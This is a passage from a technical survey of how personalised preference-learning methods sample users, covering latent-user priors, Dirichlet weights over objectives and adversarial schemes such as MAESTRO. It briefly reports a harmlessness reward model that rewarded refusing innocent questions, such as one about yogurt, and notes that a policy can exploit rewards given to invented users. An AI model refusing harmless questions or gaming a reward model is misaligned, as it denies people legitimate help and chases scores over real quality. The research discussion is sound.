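With two dimensions, the pooled posterior nearly matched the prior. With 10 or 20, the information was close to its ceiling of $\ln 60{,}000 \approx 11.0$, and the mismatch was almost as large. These results for digits may not carry over to preferences, but Poddar and colleagues use 8 to 32 dimensions in their control tasks and 512 or 1,024 in their language experiments, so we can't assume the mismatch is small there.

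### Two clusters under a standard normal prior

Suppose $z$ is one-dimensional and types A and B from the running example are equally common. Each type A annotator's posterior is centred at −3 and each type B annotator's is centred at +3, all with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior is a standard normal.

A draw from the prior has a 0.43% chance of falling between 2.6 and 3.4, which is within two standard deviations of type B's centre. The chance for type A is the same, so only 0.9% of prior draws resemble any annotator. More than two-thirds fall between −1 and 1, where there are no annotators. Of 5,000 relabelled trajectories, about 43 would have a latent vector near either cluster if the vectors came from the prior, compared with about 4,770 if they came from the pooled posterior.

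The penalty for each user is $\tfrac12(9 + 0.04 - 1 - \ln 0.04) \approx 5.63$ nats. The decomposition splits this into $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for telling two equally common types apart and 4.94 nats of mismatch.

Extra dimensions widen the gap. If the posteriors had seven more dimensions, just as narrow and all centred at zero, only about two prior draws in a million would fall within two standard deviations of a cluster in every dimension.

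*Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes such regions as holes, which are likely under the prior but which the decoder is almost never trained on. When an image or text model draws from a hole, the damage is often visible. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) gives corrupted images and sentences with broken syntax as examples. When a reward model is given a sample from a hole, it returns a number that looks like any other reward, and the policy learns to maximise it.

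That doesn't necessarily hurt real users, because an ideal policy's answer to one user doesn't depend on who else is in $\rho$. If the reward changes smoothly from −3 to +3, a real network trained mostly near zero may also extrapolate well enough to both ends. But over 99% of its updates are for users who don't exist, and these updates may move the shared parameters away from values that work well for real users.

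### What a larger β buys and costs

The weight $\beta$ multiplies both parts of the penalty, so raising it brings the pooled posterior closer to the prior but also penalizes the encoder more for distinguishing users.

Suppose a heavier weight on the penalty moves the two clusters to −0.8 and +0.8 and widens each posterior to a standard deviation of 0.6. The penalty falls from 5.63 nats to 0.51, and the mismatch falls from 4.94 to 0.04, so draws from the prior now resemble real users. But the information also falls, from 0.69 nats to 0.47, and about 9% of the vectors drawn for a type B user land on type A's side of zero, where the reward model will probably favour the short answer.

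The conflict comes partly from the shape of the posteriors. Two Gaussians can't average exactly to the prior and still identify every user, but an encoder could do both if it could give type A the left half of the bell curve and type B the right half. Kim and Kim's encoder passes its Gaussian through a series of learned transformations that can bend it into other shapes, so it could in principle come closer to doing both, but they don't report the mismatch with the prior.

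Experiments with other autoencoders show the same trade-off. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) varied the penalty's weight in an image model. At a very high weight, the pooled posterior roughly matched the prior, and more elaborate priors gave about the same image quality as the plain one. At low weights, the paper's learned prior did significantly better. For text, the density-gap paper found no holes in ordinary autoencoders, but did find them after the usual remedies for posterior collapse were applied. A collapsed encoder has no mismatch because it returns the prior for every user, so a match between the two distributions is a good sign only if $z$ still carries information.

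Poddar and colleagues chose settings for $\beta$ on opposite sides of this trade-off. In the control tasks, where $\beta$ cycled between 0 and 1, they also learned the prior's mean and variance, which improved performance and stability.

With $\beta$ at 0, as on UltraFeedback-P, nothing ties $z$ to the prior. The scale of $z$ is arbitrary, because doubling every latent vector and halving the reward model's weights on it leaves every prediction unchanged. The clusters could be at ±0.3 or at ±30. A learnable prior wouldn't help, since it receives no gradient and stays at the standard normal where it started. A developer who followed the left-hand procedure with the UltraFeedback-P reward model would have no reason to expect the draws to resemble users.

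Kim and Kim's main language setting, $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$, is nearly as loose. Sampling from posteriors, as their objective does, is safer for such a model.

### Replacing the fixed prior

The prior appears only in the mismatch term. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) shows that once the encoder and decoder are fixed, learning the best prior means fitting the pooled posterior. For the clusters at ±3, the options compare as follows.

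| Source of $z$ | Mismatch | Draws within two standard deviations of a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.94 nats | 0.9% |
| Best-fitting single Gaussian | 2.02 nats | 13% |
| Pooled posterior, or a mixture of two Gaussians that equals it | 0 | 95% |

The best single Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.01. It reaches both clusters, but 61% of its draws still fall in the gap between them. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) likewise notes, for a related kind of model, that a learned prior can move towards the posteriors, so the posteriors don't all have to move towards one fixed distribution. It also notes that a single Gaussian only approximates the optimal mixture.

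A learned Gaussian also adds less than it appears to in the table. Subtracting its mean from $z$ and dividing by its standard deviation turns the prior back into a standard normal, and the encoder and reward model can adjust their weights to compensate. In the example, this moves the clusters to about ±1 and gives the same 2.02 nats and 13%. If $\beta$ is large enough to matter, an encoder with a fixed prior can learn the same solution. The improvement that Poddar and colleagues saw therefore probably came from easier optimisation, which fits their remark about stability.

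#### Drawing from the pooled posterior

Researchers usually give two reasons against using the pooled posterior as the prior, one of which is the computation required. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that computing it means averaging over a possibly very large dataset. This matters when training the encoder, which needs the density of $z$ at every step. Policy training needs only samples, which take little compute because the developer just picks an annotator and runs the encoder once.

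The other reason, which Hoffman and Johnson raise, is overfitting, and it does carry over. With 50 annotators and narrow posteriors, the pooled posterior is little more than 50 isolated points. A policy trained on it gets no training on the regions between them, where new users may well fall. A broad prior covers those regions, but this helps only if the reward model gives sensible scores there, and it wasn't trained on them either.

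Sampling annotators also lets developers control the proportions of user types. If 75% of the annotators were type A, the pooled posterior would be 75% type A, and a developer could change that ratio by sampling type B more often. A standard normal prior would put half its draws on each side of zero whatever the ratio. Some reward normalisation also depends on sampling the same users repeatedly. Wang and colleagues keep running reward statistics for each cluster of users, but a vector drawn from a continuous prior has no assigned cluster.

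#### Fitting a richer prior

A middle course is to fit a flexible distribution to the encoder's output. *VAE with a VampPrior* (2017) proposed a mixture of $K$ posteriors,

$$p(z) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_\psi(z\mid u_k),$$

where the pseudo-inputs $u_k$ are artificial data points that training adjusts along with the network. In preference learning, each would be an invented history of choices. Two are enough for the example if the types are equally common. A 75/25 split needs four, three of them in type A's cluster, because all components have equal weight.

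Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *VampPrior Unleashed*, identify two weaknesses of this design. One is that the encoder sets the width of both the posteriors and the prior's components. Narrow posteriors help prediction, but a good prior built from a few components needs those components to be wide. Giving each component its own width brought the prior closer to the pooled posterior in all 36 configurations they compared. Users sampled from wider components would also fill some of the space between annotators.

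The second weakness is that the prior gives all its components equal weight. On test data with three clusters, a prior with 40 components used all 40 and split each cluster into arbitrary pieces. Stirn and colleagues replaced the equal weights with a Dirichlet process, which favours a few large components, and the resulting prior kept only three. In user sampling, each component would correspond to a kind of user, and its weight to that kind's share of training. The experiments used images, synthetic points and single-cell measurements, so this application is untested.

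Developers with a finished reward model can still fit a distribution to its latent vectors and sample users from it. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) does this by encoding the training data and fitting a Gaussian or a ten-component mixture to the results. The reward model doesn't change, so this works even if it was trained with $\beta = 0$. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) found that a prior trained afterwards gave much lower density than a standard normal to latent vectors that the encoder rarely produces. The resampled-priors paper instead keeps a simple prior and trains a rejection step to discard such vectors. It deliberately avoids matching the pooled posterior exactly, to prevent overfitting.

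### Means, samples and short histories

A developer who draws inferred users must also choose between the posterior's mean and a sample from it. Means are less noisy, but a policy trained only on means gets just one point per history. Under Poddar and colleagues' deployment procedure, which samples $z$, that policy would receive vectors it had never trained on. Training on samples and deploying with means is safer because the training covers the area around each mean. The policy can then handle a system that sets the variance to zero, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* does during evaluation.

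The length of the history matters too. Suppose that the posterior at +3 comes from eight comparisons and that each contributes equally precise evidence. Under exact Bayesian updating, the posterior's precision (one over its variance) is 25, of which the prior supplies 1 and each comparison 3. For a user with only two comparisons, the precision is 7, so the posterior's standard deviation is 0.38 instead of 0.20 and its centre is, on average, 2.68 instead of 3. A policy trained only on eight-comparison histories would often receive vectors for that user unlike those in its training data.

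A learned encoder may not follow this formula, particularly when $\beta = 0$, because nothing then pulls its estimates for users it is uncertain about towards the prior. Its behaviour on short histories depends on whether it was trained on them. Poddar and colleagues used eight comparisons per user in the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P and between two and eight in the four-user version.

Kim and Kim measured how much accuracy the reward model loses with shorter histories. On the four-user version, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, their method correctly predicted 61.6% of choices at the usual history length, 4.5 percentage points more than a pooled reward. With two to four comparisons per user, it predicted 58.1%, 1.2 points more than the pooled reward. If a policy were trained only on full histories, the reward model would therefore predict its training users' preferences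 much more accurately than those of most new users. Developers can avoid this by cutting each annotator's history to a length typical of deployment before encoding it.

### The control experiments

Poddar and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and simulated users.

| Task | Users | How the robot acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 goals | Policy trained on prior draws | Success comparable to a policy told the true goal |
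| Maze | 10 goals | Policy trained on prior draws | Reached the individual goals more often than the baseline, which settled on one |
| Ravens: a robot arm places a box | 2 locations | Policy trained on prior draws | Placed the box where the user wanted it, while the baselines picked a location at random |
| Habitat: a robot puts away a bowl | 5 users, then 100 | Takes the location with the highest reward | Clearly better than the baselines, even with 100 users |
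| Habitat: a robot tidies a kitchen | Sort by material or by function | Takes the location with the highest reward | Followed the user's rule, more accurately with more answers from the user |

The results support conditioning on a latent user over the two baselines, a pooled reward and Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of rewards but doesn't identify the current user. They provide much less evidence about where $z$ should come from. The Habitat result with 100 users involves no policy training and no draws from the prior. Only the maze and robot arm experiments test prior sampling, with at most ten kinds of user, and neither compares it with sampling from posteriors.

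Conditions in these tasks were also favourable to prior sampling. The penalty was active for most of training, the prior was learnable and the latent vectors were short, all of which should limit the mismatch. Learning only from recorded behaviour offers further protection. In the robot-arm data, a noisy motion planner carries the box to one of the two locations that users want. A meaningless reward for an invented user can make the policy choose the wrong location, but is unlikely to produce a new behaviour. A language policy that writes its own answers during training is not restricted to recorded behaviour, so it can search for whatever text the reward model happens to score highly.

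Even the successful maze policy needed a larger network for tasks with more than five users, so the team replaced its two layers of 256 units with four layers of 1,024.

### Language policies with latent variables

Like Poddar and colleagues, later researchers often test language reward models with latent users but don't train a policy. *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, includes variational preference learning but not its policy stage. Several other projects train a language model with a latent variable, but the variable often represents something other than a user.

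*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest mathematically. Its policy $\pi(y\mid x,z)$ is conditioned on a mixture $z$ of discrete codes, each meant to represent a factor behind people's preferences, such as safety or brevity. During training, a posterior network infers the mixture given which of two answers won, while a prior network learns to predict that mixture from the prompt alone. For a new prompt, the model draws $z$ from this learned prior. Using the posterior in training and the prior afterward is the reverse of variational preference learning, and the method handles the mismatch by training the prior to follow the posterior.

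The method improved three training algorithms on three base models. One of the algorithms was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy from recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. But the codes describe what a prompt calls for, whoever writes it. For example, "How can I kill a Python process" needs less weight on safety than a question about killing a person. Gong and colleagues leave personalised codes to future work.

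*Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (2024) personalises text by drawing a latent variable $z$ from a standard normal prior, where $z$ summarises the traits of an answer.

1. For each of a person's comparisons, an encoder computes the posterior of $z$ for the chosen answer and for the rejected one.
2. The algorithm draws several values of $z$ from the prior.
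3. It scores each value by its density under the chosen answer's posterior divided by its density under the rejected answer's.
4. It pairs higher-scoring values with lower-scoring ones and uses DPO to train a small personal encoder to produce the better ones.

The method takes little compute because the language model never changes, but the same mismatch can still affect it. If the posteriors lie far from the prior, the algorithm compares candidates using densities deep in the tails of both distributions, where a Gaussian approximation is least reliable.

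*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses a latent variable to select among several expert policies and can weight them differently for each user. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) adapts both reward models and language policies with neural processes, networks that make predictions from a small set of examples.

DPO mostly settles where to draw $z$, because each recorded comparison comes from an annotator, so the training users are the annotators. A user sampled from the prior has no choices to learn from unless a reward model generates them. Kim and Kim note that their objective extends to DPO, and their procedure suits it because every latent vector comes with a real person's choices.

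The best evidence that a policy can learn from inferred users comes from *P-GenRM* (2026), whose personalised reward model represents users by their past preferences instead of latent vectors. The paper trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B against this reward model, one with GRPO and the other with DPO on pairs that the reward model had ranked. Three language models judged how well the answers suited each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. Over five runs, the 95% confidence intervals of the two 8-billion-parameter policies had lower limits of 3.30 and 3.33, above the upper limits of 3.17 and 3.23 for the 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison. Both policies trained on real users' histories, so the result supports sampling inferred users but doesn't test sampling users from a prior.

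## Sampling weights over named objectives

A prior over latent vectors can produce users whom the reward model never learned to score. This can't happen when the user context is a set of preference weights over named objectives. Developers who have separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour can score an answer for any user with a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y,w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

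Every valid $w$ describes a possible user, and developers don't need an encoder. They still have to decide how often to draw each $w$. Researchers have compared sampling distributions more directly for these weights than for any other kind of user context.

### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

The possible weight vectors form a simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. A user at a corner cares about only one objective. Researchers in this area want a single policy that covers the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without making another worse.

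An example in *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) shows why training only at the corners isn't enough. One prompt has three possible answers, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives. A user who cares only about the first objective wants the first answer. A user with equal weights wants the third, which scores 0.75 for them, against 0.5 for either of the others. The third answer is best for any user whose weight on the first objective is between 0.25 and 0.75, but training only at the corners never favors it. Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and then averages their parameters, fails on this example.

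The usual way to draw weights is from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$p(w) \propto \prod_{m} w_m^{\alpha_m - 1}.$$

The positive numbers $\alpha_m$ are its concentrations, and the average weight on objective $m$ is $\alpha_m$ divided by their sum. If all the concentrations are equal to 1, every point of the simplex is equally likely. Below 1, draws gather near the corners and edges, and above 1 they gather near the centre. For two objectives the differences are large:

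| Concentration | One objective has over 90% of the weight | Both have between 40% and 60% | The compromise answer is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% | 90% |

The number of objectives also affects how often uniform sampling produces a user with one clear priority. With three objectives, 75% of draws give one of them more than half the weight. With ten, only 2% do, so a policy would rarely be trained on such users.

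### Fixed distributions

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses up to ten objectives. It fine-tunes a language model by adding a low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix, and the preference weights set the strength of some directions in that added matrix. Each training iteration draws one vector of preference weights at random and optimises the corresponding objective. Lee and colleagues describe the distribution as uniform with extra mass on the corners, which partly offsets how rarely uniform sampling reaches them.

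Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the whole Pareto front if the model can reach the optimum for every weight vector. In that idealised case, the choice of sampling distribution $\rho$ makes no difference. They consider the assumption easy to satisfy, but other researchers have found that $\rho$ matters a good deal in practice.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan et al., 2025) writes the weights into the prompt as text. Its algorithm, MO-ODPO, draws a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution for each prompt, rounds the weights to one decimal place and generates two answers. It then computes the weighted score of each answer and applies DPO with the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer.

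They had to tune the concentration for each task. The best value was 1.0 on Anthropic's HH dialogues, where the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.7 on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise. A low concentration on the dialogues produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, while a high concentration on the summaries produced a policy whose answers stayed around a single trade-off whatever weights it received.

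The way DPO labels pairs may be one reason why no single concentration works everywhere. Suppose one answer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 0.1 on harmlessness. It wins unless the weight on helpfulness falls below about 9%, so sampling mostly near the centre gives this pair the same label almost every time, and the policy learns almost nothing from it about how to use the weights. If the two differences were equal in size, the label would change at 50%, and sampling near the centre would often produce both labels. The useful region of the simplex therefore depends on the reward models and on the answers the policy currently writes.

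Wang, Kidambi and colleagues compared concentrations of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on TL;DR, using a policy with three billion parameters. Lower concentrations tended to widen the range of trade-offs the policies could offer but slightly worsen the front. The paper confusingly calls the 0.3 distribution "more narrow", although it produces more draws near the corners than the others do. The results therefore agree with those of Gupta and colleagues on the same dataset.

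The effect also depends on how the policy receives the weights. Conditional Language Policy keeps a separate copy of some or all parameters for each objective and averages the copies in proportion to $w$. When it averaged all the parameters or just the attention layers, it behaved much the same under every distribution tested, while policies that read the weights from the prompt were sensitive to the choice. This makes sense because two users at opposite corners use different parameter copies by construction, whereas a prompt-conditioned policy has to learn what the numbers mean. In a separate news-summary experiment, the averaging methods offered a wide range of trade-offs after 10,000 training steps. The prompt-conditioned policy needed 60,000, and its range was still narrower. The paper recommends uniform sampling as a default and warns that high concentrations can make the policy more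 likely to ignore the weights.

Another option is to choose a finite set of weight vectors in advance and sample from it during training. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called MOC, which also penalises the policy when its average reward vector is too far from the weight vector. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness is therefore also a target reward of 0.8, which makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale as the weights. The penalty is meant to address problems like one seen in a simple game where an agent can either fish or gather wood. Policies trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards mostly pursued one of them, even when the weights specified a mixture.

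He and colleagues report that MOC generalises to weight vectors outside its training set. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, analyse how closely training points must be spaced in a simpler case, where the policy is conditioned on a single number for its level of risk aversion. Under their assumptions, the shortfall at an unseen level is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, $h$ is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels, and $L$ limits how quickly performance can change with the level. If a similar bound holds for preference weights, a fine grid becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. A spacing of 0.1 takes 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten.

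The sampling distribution can also change on a fixed schedule. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which starts with equal weights and widens their range during training. The paper compares LambdaMix with four other conditioned policies, including versions of Panacea, MOC and prompt-conditioned Conditional Language Policy. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for the most responsive of the other four. But LambdaMix also trains a separate adapter for each objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect.

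All of these distributions share a limit when the reward is a weighted sum. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out that optimising fixed weighted sums misses the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, however many weight vectors are sampled. The paper instead adjusts the weights during training to find better trade-offs. The resulting policy takes no preference input, so the method solves a different problem from sampling users.

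### Moving the distribution during training

If the right distribution depends on the objectives and on the current policy, a developer could let training choose it. Lee and colleagues do this with MAESTRO, which treats training as a game between the policy and an adversary that controls the Dirichlet:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

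where $J_w(\pi_\theta)$ is the average weighted reward that the policy earns when it receives $w$. The adversary starts with every concentration at 1. Each iteration then runs as follows.

1. **Draw.** Take eight prompts and draw a weight vector for each from the current Dirichlet. Put the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".
2. **Score.** Let the policy answer, and score each answer on every objective. Replace each score with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how the answer compares with the other seven on that objective. Combine these numbers using the weights to get $R_j$ for answer $j$.
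3. **Move.** Estimate how the average result would change with each concentration, using the average $b$ of the eight results as a baseline:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j - b)\big(\ln w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\ln w_i]\big).$$

4. **Clip.** Multiply each $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-\eta \hat g_i)$ and keep the result between 0.001 and 100. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
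5. **Update the policy.** Draw new weight vectors from the updated Dirichlet for 64 prompts and train the policy on the raw weighted rewards. This step uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.

At the start, the expected value of $\ln w_i$ is −1 for two objectives. For a user with equal weights, both logarithms are −0.69, which is above −1, so a below-average score raises both concentrations and moves later draws towards equal weights. For a user with weights (0.9, 0.1), the logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, so a below-average score raises the first concentration, lowers the second, and shifts later draws towards users who care more about the first objective.

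If the adversary picked only the single worst weight vector, training would improve one point at a time and jump whenever the worst point changed. A Dirichlet with limited concentration spreads the training over a neighbourhood. It can favour one region in the interior or several corners at once, but not two separate regions in the interior. The estimates are also noisy because each move is based on only eight answers.

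### Results for the adaptive distribution

The cleanest test fixes the Dirichlet distribution and keeps everything else in MAESTRO the same. Lee and colleagues tried concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset that MO-ODPO also used. A concentration of 5, which favours near-equal weights, was the best of the three for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair. It was the worst for humour and helpfulness, where it collapsed the range of trade-offs. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first and a much larger one on the second.

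The harmless–helpful result agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found using a different model and training algorithm. The difference between pairs of objectives may come from how strongly the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. The rankings matched for 26% of answer pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for two summarisation objectives, quality and faithfulness. When objectives strongly conflict, even moderate changes in the weights may often change which answer is better. When they conflict less, the better answer may change only at extreme weights, so training may need to include those weights. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiments don't test it.

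The broader comparison covers methods that differ in much more than their sampling. Like Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups averages the parameters of several models, but it trains each model on a mixture of rewards. Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt and uses supervised training. In the table, hypervolume is the area of score combinations that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. "Worst" is the lowest average weighted reward for any of the eleven weight vectors tested. Higher is better for both measures.

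| Method | BeaverTails, harmless–helpful: hypervolume / worst | BeaverTails, humour–helpful: hypervolume / worst | Summarisation: hypervolume / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 / 0.02 | 4.55 / −0.05 | 1.32 / −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 / 0.32 | 4.46 / 0.20 | 0.79 / −0.62 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 / 0.29 | 5.54 / 0.35 | 0.92 / −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 / 0.41 | 6.98 / 0.67 | 1.47 / −0.18 |
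| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 0.76 | 8.87 / 1.08 | 1.48 / −0.28 |

On BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests, MAESTRO leads clearly on both measures. On summarisation, it leads Bone Soups in hypervolume by 0.008, far less than the variation between training runs, and three methods have better results for their worst-served user. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little the two summarisation objectives conflict, which leaves the adversary little to find.

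For HH-RLHF they plot the fronts instead of giving these figures. MAESTRO's front is the outermost for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the harmlessness reward model rewarded refusals even for innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised the same refusals. Sampling more users near the harmless corner would further train the policy to refuse such questions, so a region with poor results doesn't always need more training.

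MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours on BeaverTails. Rewarded Soups took 18.53, Bone Soups at least 18.78, Rewards-in-Context 20.12 and Panacea 20.37. Training a separate policy for each of the eleven weight vectors took 101.94. MAESTRO is probably faster mostly because it trains one model for one epoch, rather than because of the adversary. Sampling weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution would take slightly less time, since it wouldn't need the eight extra answers per iteration.

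### Low return and high regret

MAESTRO's adversary looks for users with low returns. A low return can mean that the policy hasn't learned to serve a user, or that no policy could serve that user much better. Regret separates these cases by comparing the policy with the best attainable result for the same user:

$$\mathrm{regret}(w) = V^*(w) - J_w(\pi), \qquad V^*(w) = \max_{\pi'} J_w(\pi').$$

This example uses the three earlier answers, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), without the penalty. The policy always gives a user with equal weights the compromise answer, (0.75, 0.75). It gives a user who cares only about the first objective the first answer 20% of the time and the compromise otherwise.

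| User's weights | Current return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

An adversary that minimises return picks the first user, who has nothing left to gain. One that maximises regret picks the second.

This mistake is likely whenever objectives conflict. Any one policy's weighted return is linear in $w$, and $V^*$ is the maximum over policies, so $V^*$ is convex. In the middle of the simplex, it can fall below the weighted average of its corner values but not rise above it. Lee and colleagues found that returns were far higher at the corners than near the centre, and concluded that their adversary concentrates on trade-offs that are hard because the objectives conflict. But a perfectly trained policy would also have lower returns near the centre, so this pattern doesn't show whether more training there would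 help.

The results on HH-RLHF make the adversary's behaviour harder to explain. A fixed centre-heavy distribution was the worst choice for humour and helpfulness, yet MAESTRO did well. If the adversary moved towards the centre there too, MAESTRO may have done well because training began with uniform sampling, or because the distribution did not move far. A plot of the concentrations over training would help distinguish these explanations.

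#### What normalisation changes

Reward normalisation affects which users appear badly served. Adding 10 to every humour score wouldn't change which answer any user prefers, but it would raise returns for users who value humour. An adversary that used raw returns would then avoid those users. Regret doesn't change, because the extra amount appears in both $V^*$ and $J_w$ and cancels.

MAESTRO's comparison with the other answers in the batch also removes this kind of offset. When differences between rewards are small, the adversary's score is approximately a constant plus a multiple of $w \cdot (r - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the batch's average reward vector. But this centred return still isn't regret. In the three-answer example, a perfect policy under uniform sampling has an average reward of 0.625 on each objective. The centred score is 0.375 for a corner user and 0.125 for a user with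 equal weights, so the user with equal weights still looks worse served, although neither has any regret. Centring corrects for one objective having higher scores overall, but it doesn't remove the dip in scores for users with mixed weights.

When Lee and colleagues instead rescaled each reward to its known range for the adversary, the fronts hardly changed. The main advantage of their version is that developers don't need to know the ranges.

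Differences in scale are another problem because they change what the weights mean. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues rescale two rewards to run from 0 to 1: a factuality reward that runs from −7 to 0, and a summary-quality reward that runs from −1.6 to 2. Without this step, the factuality reward would cover almost twice the range of the other, and equal weights would act more like 66% and 34%. A distribution centred on equal weights would then in effect be centred on users who favour factuality. Regret doesn't solve this, since it is measured in the same units.

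Normalising rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt can improve results, but it makes the objective less clear. Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward this way before applying the weights. In their helpfulness and harmlessness experiment on the nine-billion-parameter model, this raised hypervolume from 0.848 to 0.874. As they acknowledge, the scale then depends on the answers in each group, so the policy may not be optimising any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. A worst-case adversary would also have to use the scores from before this step, because ordinary group normalisation makes every user's average advantage zero, so all users look equally well served.

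#### Estimating regret

Regret is difficult to use because developers don't know $V^*(w)$. They can estimate it by training a separate policy for each weight vector, but in the BeaverTails experiment that took more than eleven times as long as MAESTRO.

A cheaper check uses answers the policy has already written. Because the developer has each answer's score on every objective, it costs almost nothing to rescore the answers written for one user with another user's weights. If user $w$ would be happier with the answers written for $w'$, the regret for $w$ is at least the difference:

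$$\mathrm{regret}(w) \;\ge\; \max_{w'}\; w\cdot\big(\mathbf J(\pi(\cdot\mid w')) - \mathbf J(\pi(\cdot\mid w))\big),$$

where $\mathbf J$ lists the average reward on each objective. This would find cases in which the policy can already write what a user wants but gives it to somebody else. It would miss good answers that the policy never writes for anyone. None of the methods above uses this check to choose weights, so its value for sampling is untested.

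A policy that comes close to the best result for every user does well on both criteria, maximising the lowest return and minimising the largest regret. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return for every weight vector is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return. Its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ by definition. The criteria lead to different policies when users compete for limited capacity. Maximising the lowest return can greatly reduce other users' returns to raise the lowest one slightly, whereas minimising the largest regret evens out how far each user's return falls below the best achievable for that user.

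### Worst-case training over groups

In MAESTRO, a worst-case distribution mainly decides where a policy that sees its user should practise. It has a different role when one shared policy gives everybody the same distribution of answers. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, learns reward models for groups with different preferences and trains a single policy to maximise the lowest group reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

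The groups here can't all get what they want, so the worst-case rule determines whose preferences take priority. Zhong and colleagues cite the method's "impossibility of alignment" result to argue against using a single reward for people who disagree.

In the running example, with the user hidden, the worst-off group does best when the policy gives each answer half the time. Equal sampling produces the same policy, even though 75% of annotators are type A. If we subtract 2 from both of type B's rewards, type B always has the lower reward, so the worst-case rule trains for type B alone. The policy then gives the long answer 88% of the time, and type A gets the short answer only 12% of the time. The subtraction doesn't change anyone's preferences, so comparisons between answers couldn't reveal it. Using regret instead of reward would still treat the two types equally.

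Group-robust preference optimisation applies the worst-case idea to DPO. It gives more weight to groups with a higher training loss, so it needs no separate reward model and avoids the arbitrary constant that comes with one. But training may be unable to remove some of that loss. A group that picks its preferred answer 73% of the time, as both types do in the running example, has a loss of at least 0.58 on each comparison. The minimum is 0.69 for a group that picks at random and approaches zero for one that always makes the same choice. The method may therefore keep giving weight to the least consistent group even after that group's loss has reached its minimum. Subtracting each group's minimum loss would fix this, but estimating the minimum requires knowing how noisy the group's choices are.

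*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also builds on DPO, but aims for a policy that still works when the preferences of deployment users differ from those in the dataset, for example across regions or over time. Sampling evenly over named objectives doesn't measure this gap between annotators and deployment users, because it doesn't require knowing how common each weight vector is.

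### What changes for latent vectors and personas

Worst-case sampling is workable on the simplex partly because the simplex is bounded and every point on it represents a coherent user. Learned latent spaces lack these properties. A Gaussian latent space is unbounded, so an adversary could keep moving towards vectors unlike any annotator's, where low scores may only reflect how the reward model extrapolates. Limiting the adversary to a region where the prior density is high doesn't solve this if that region also contains vectors unlike any annotator's.

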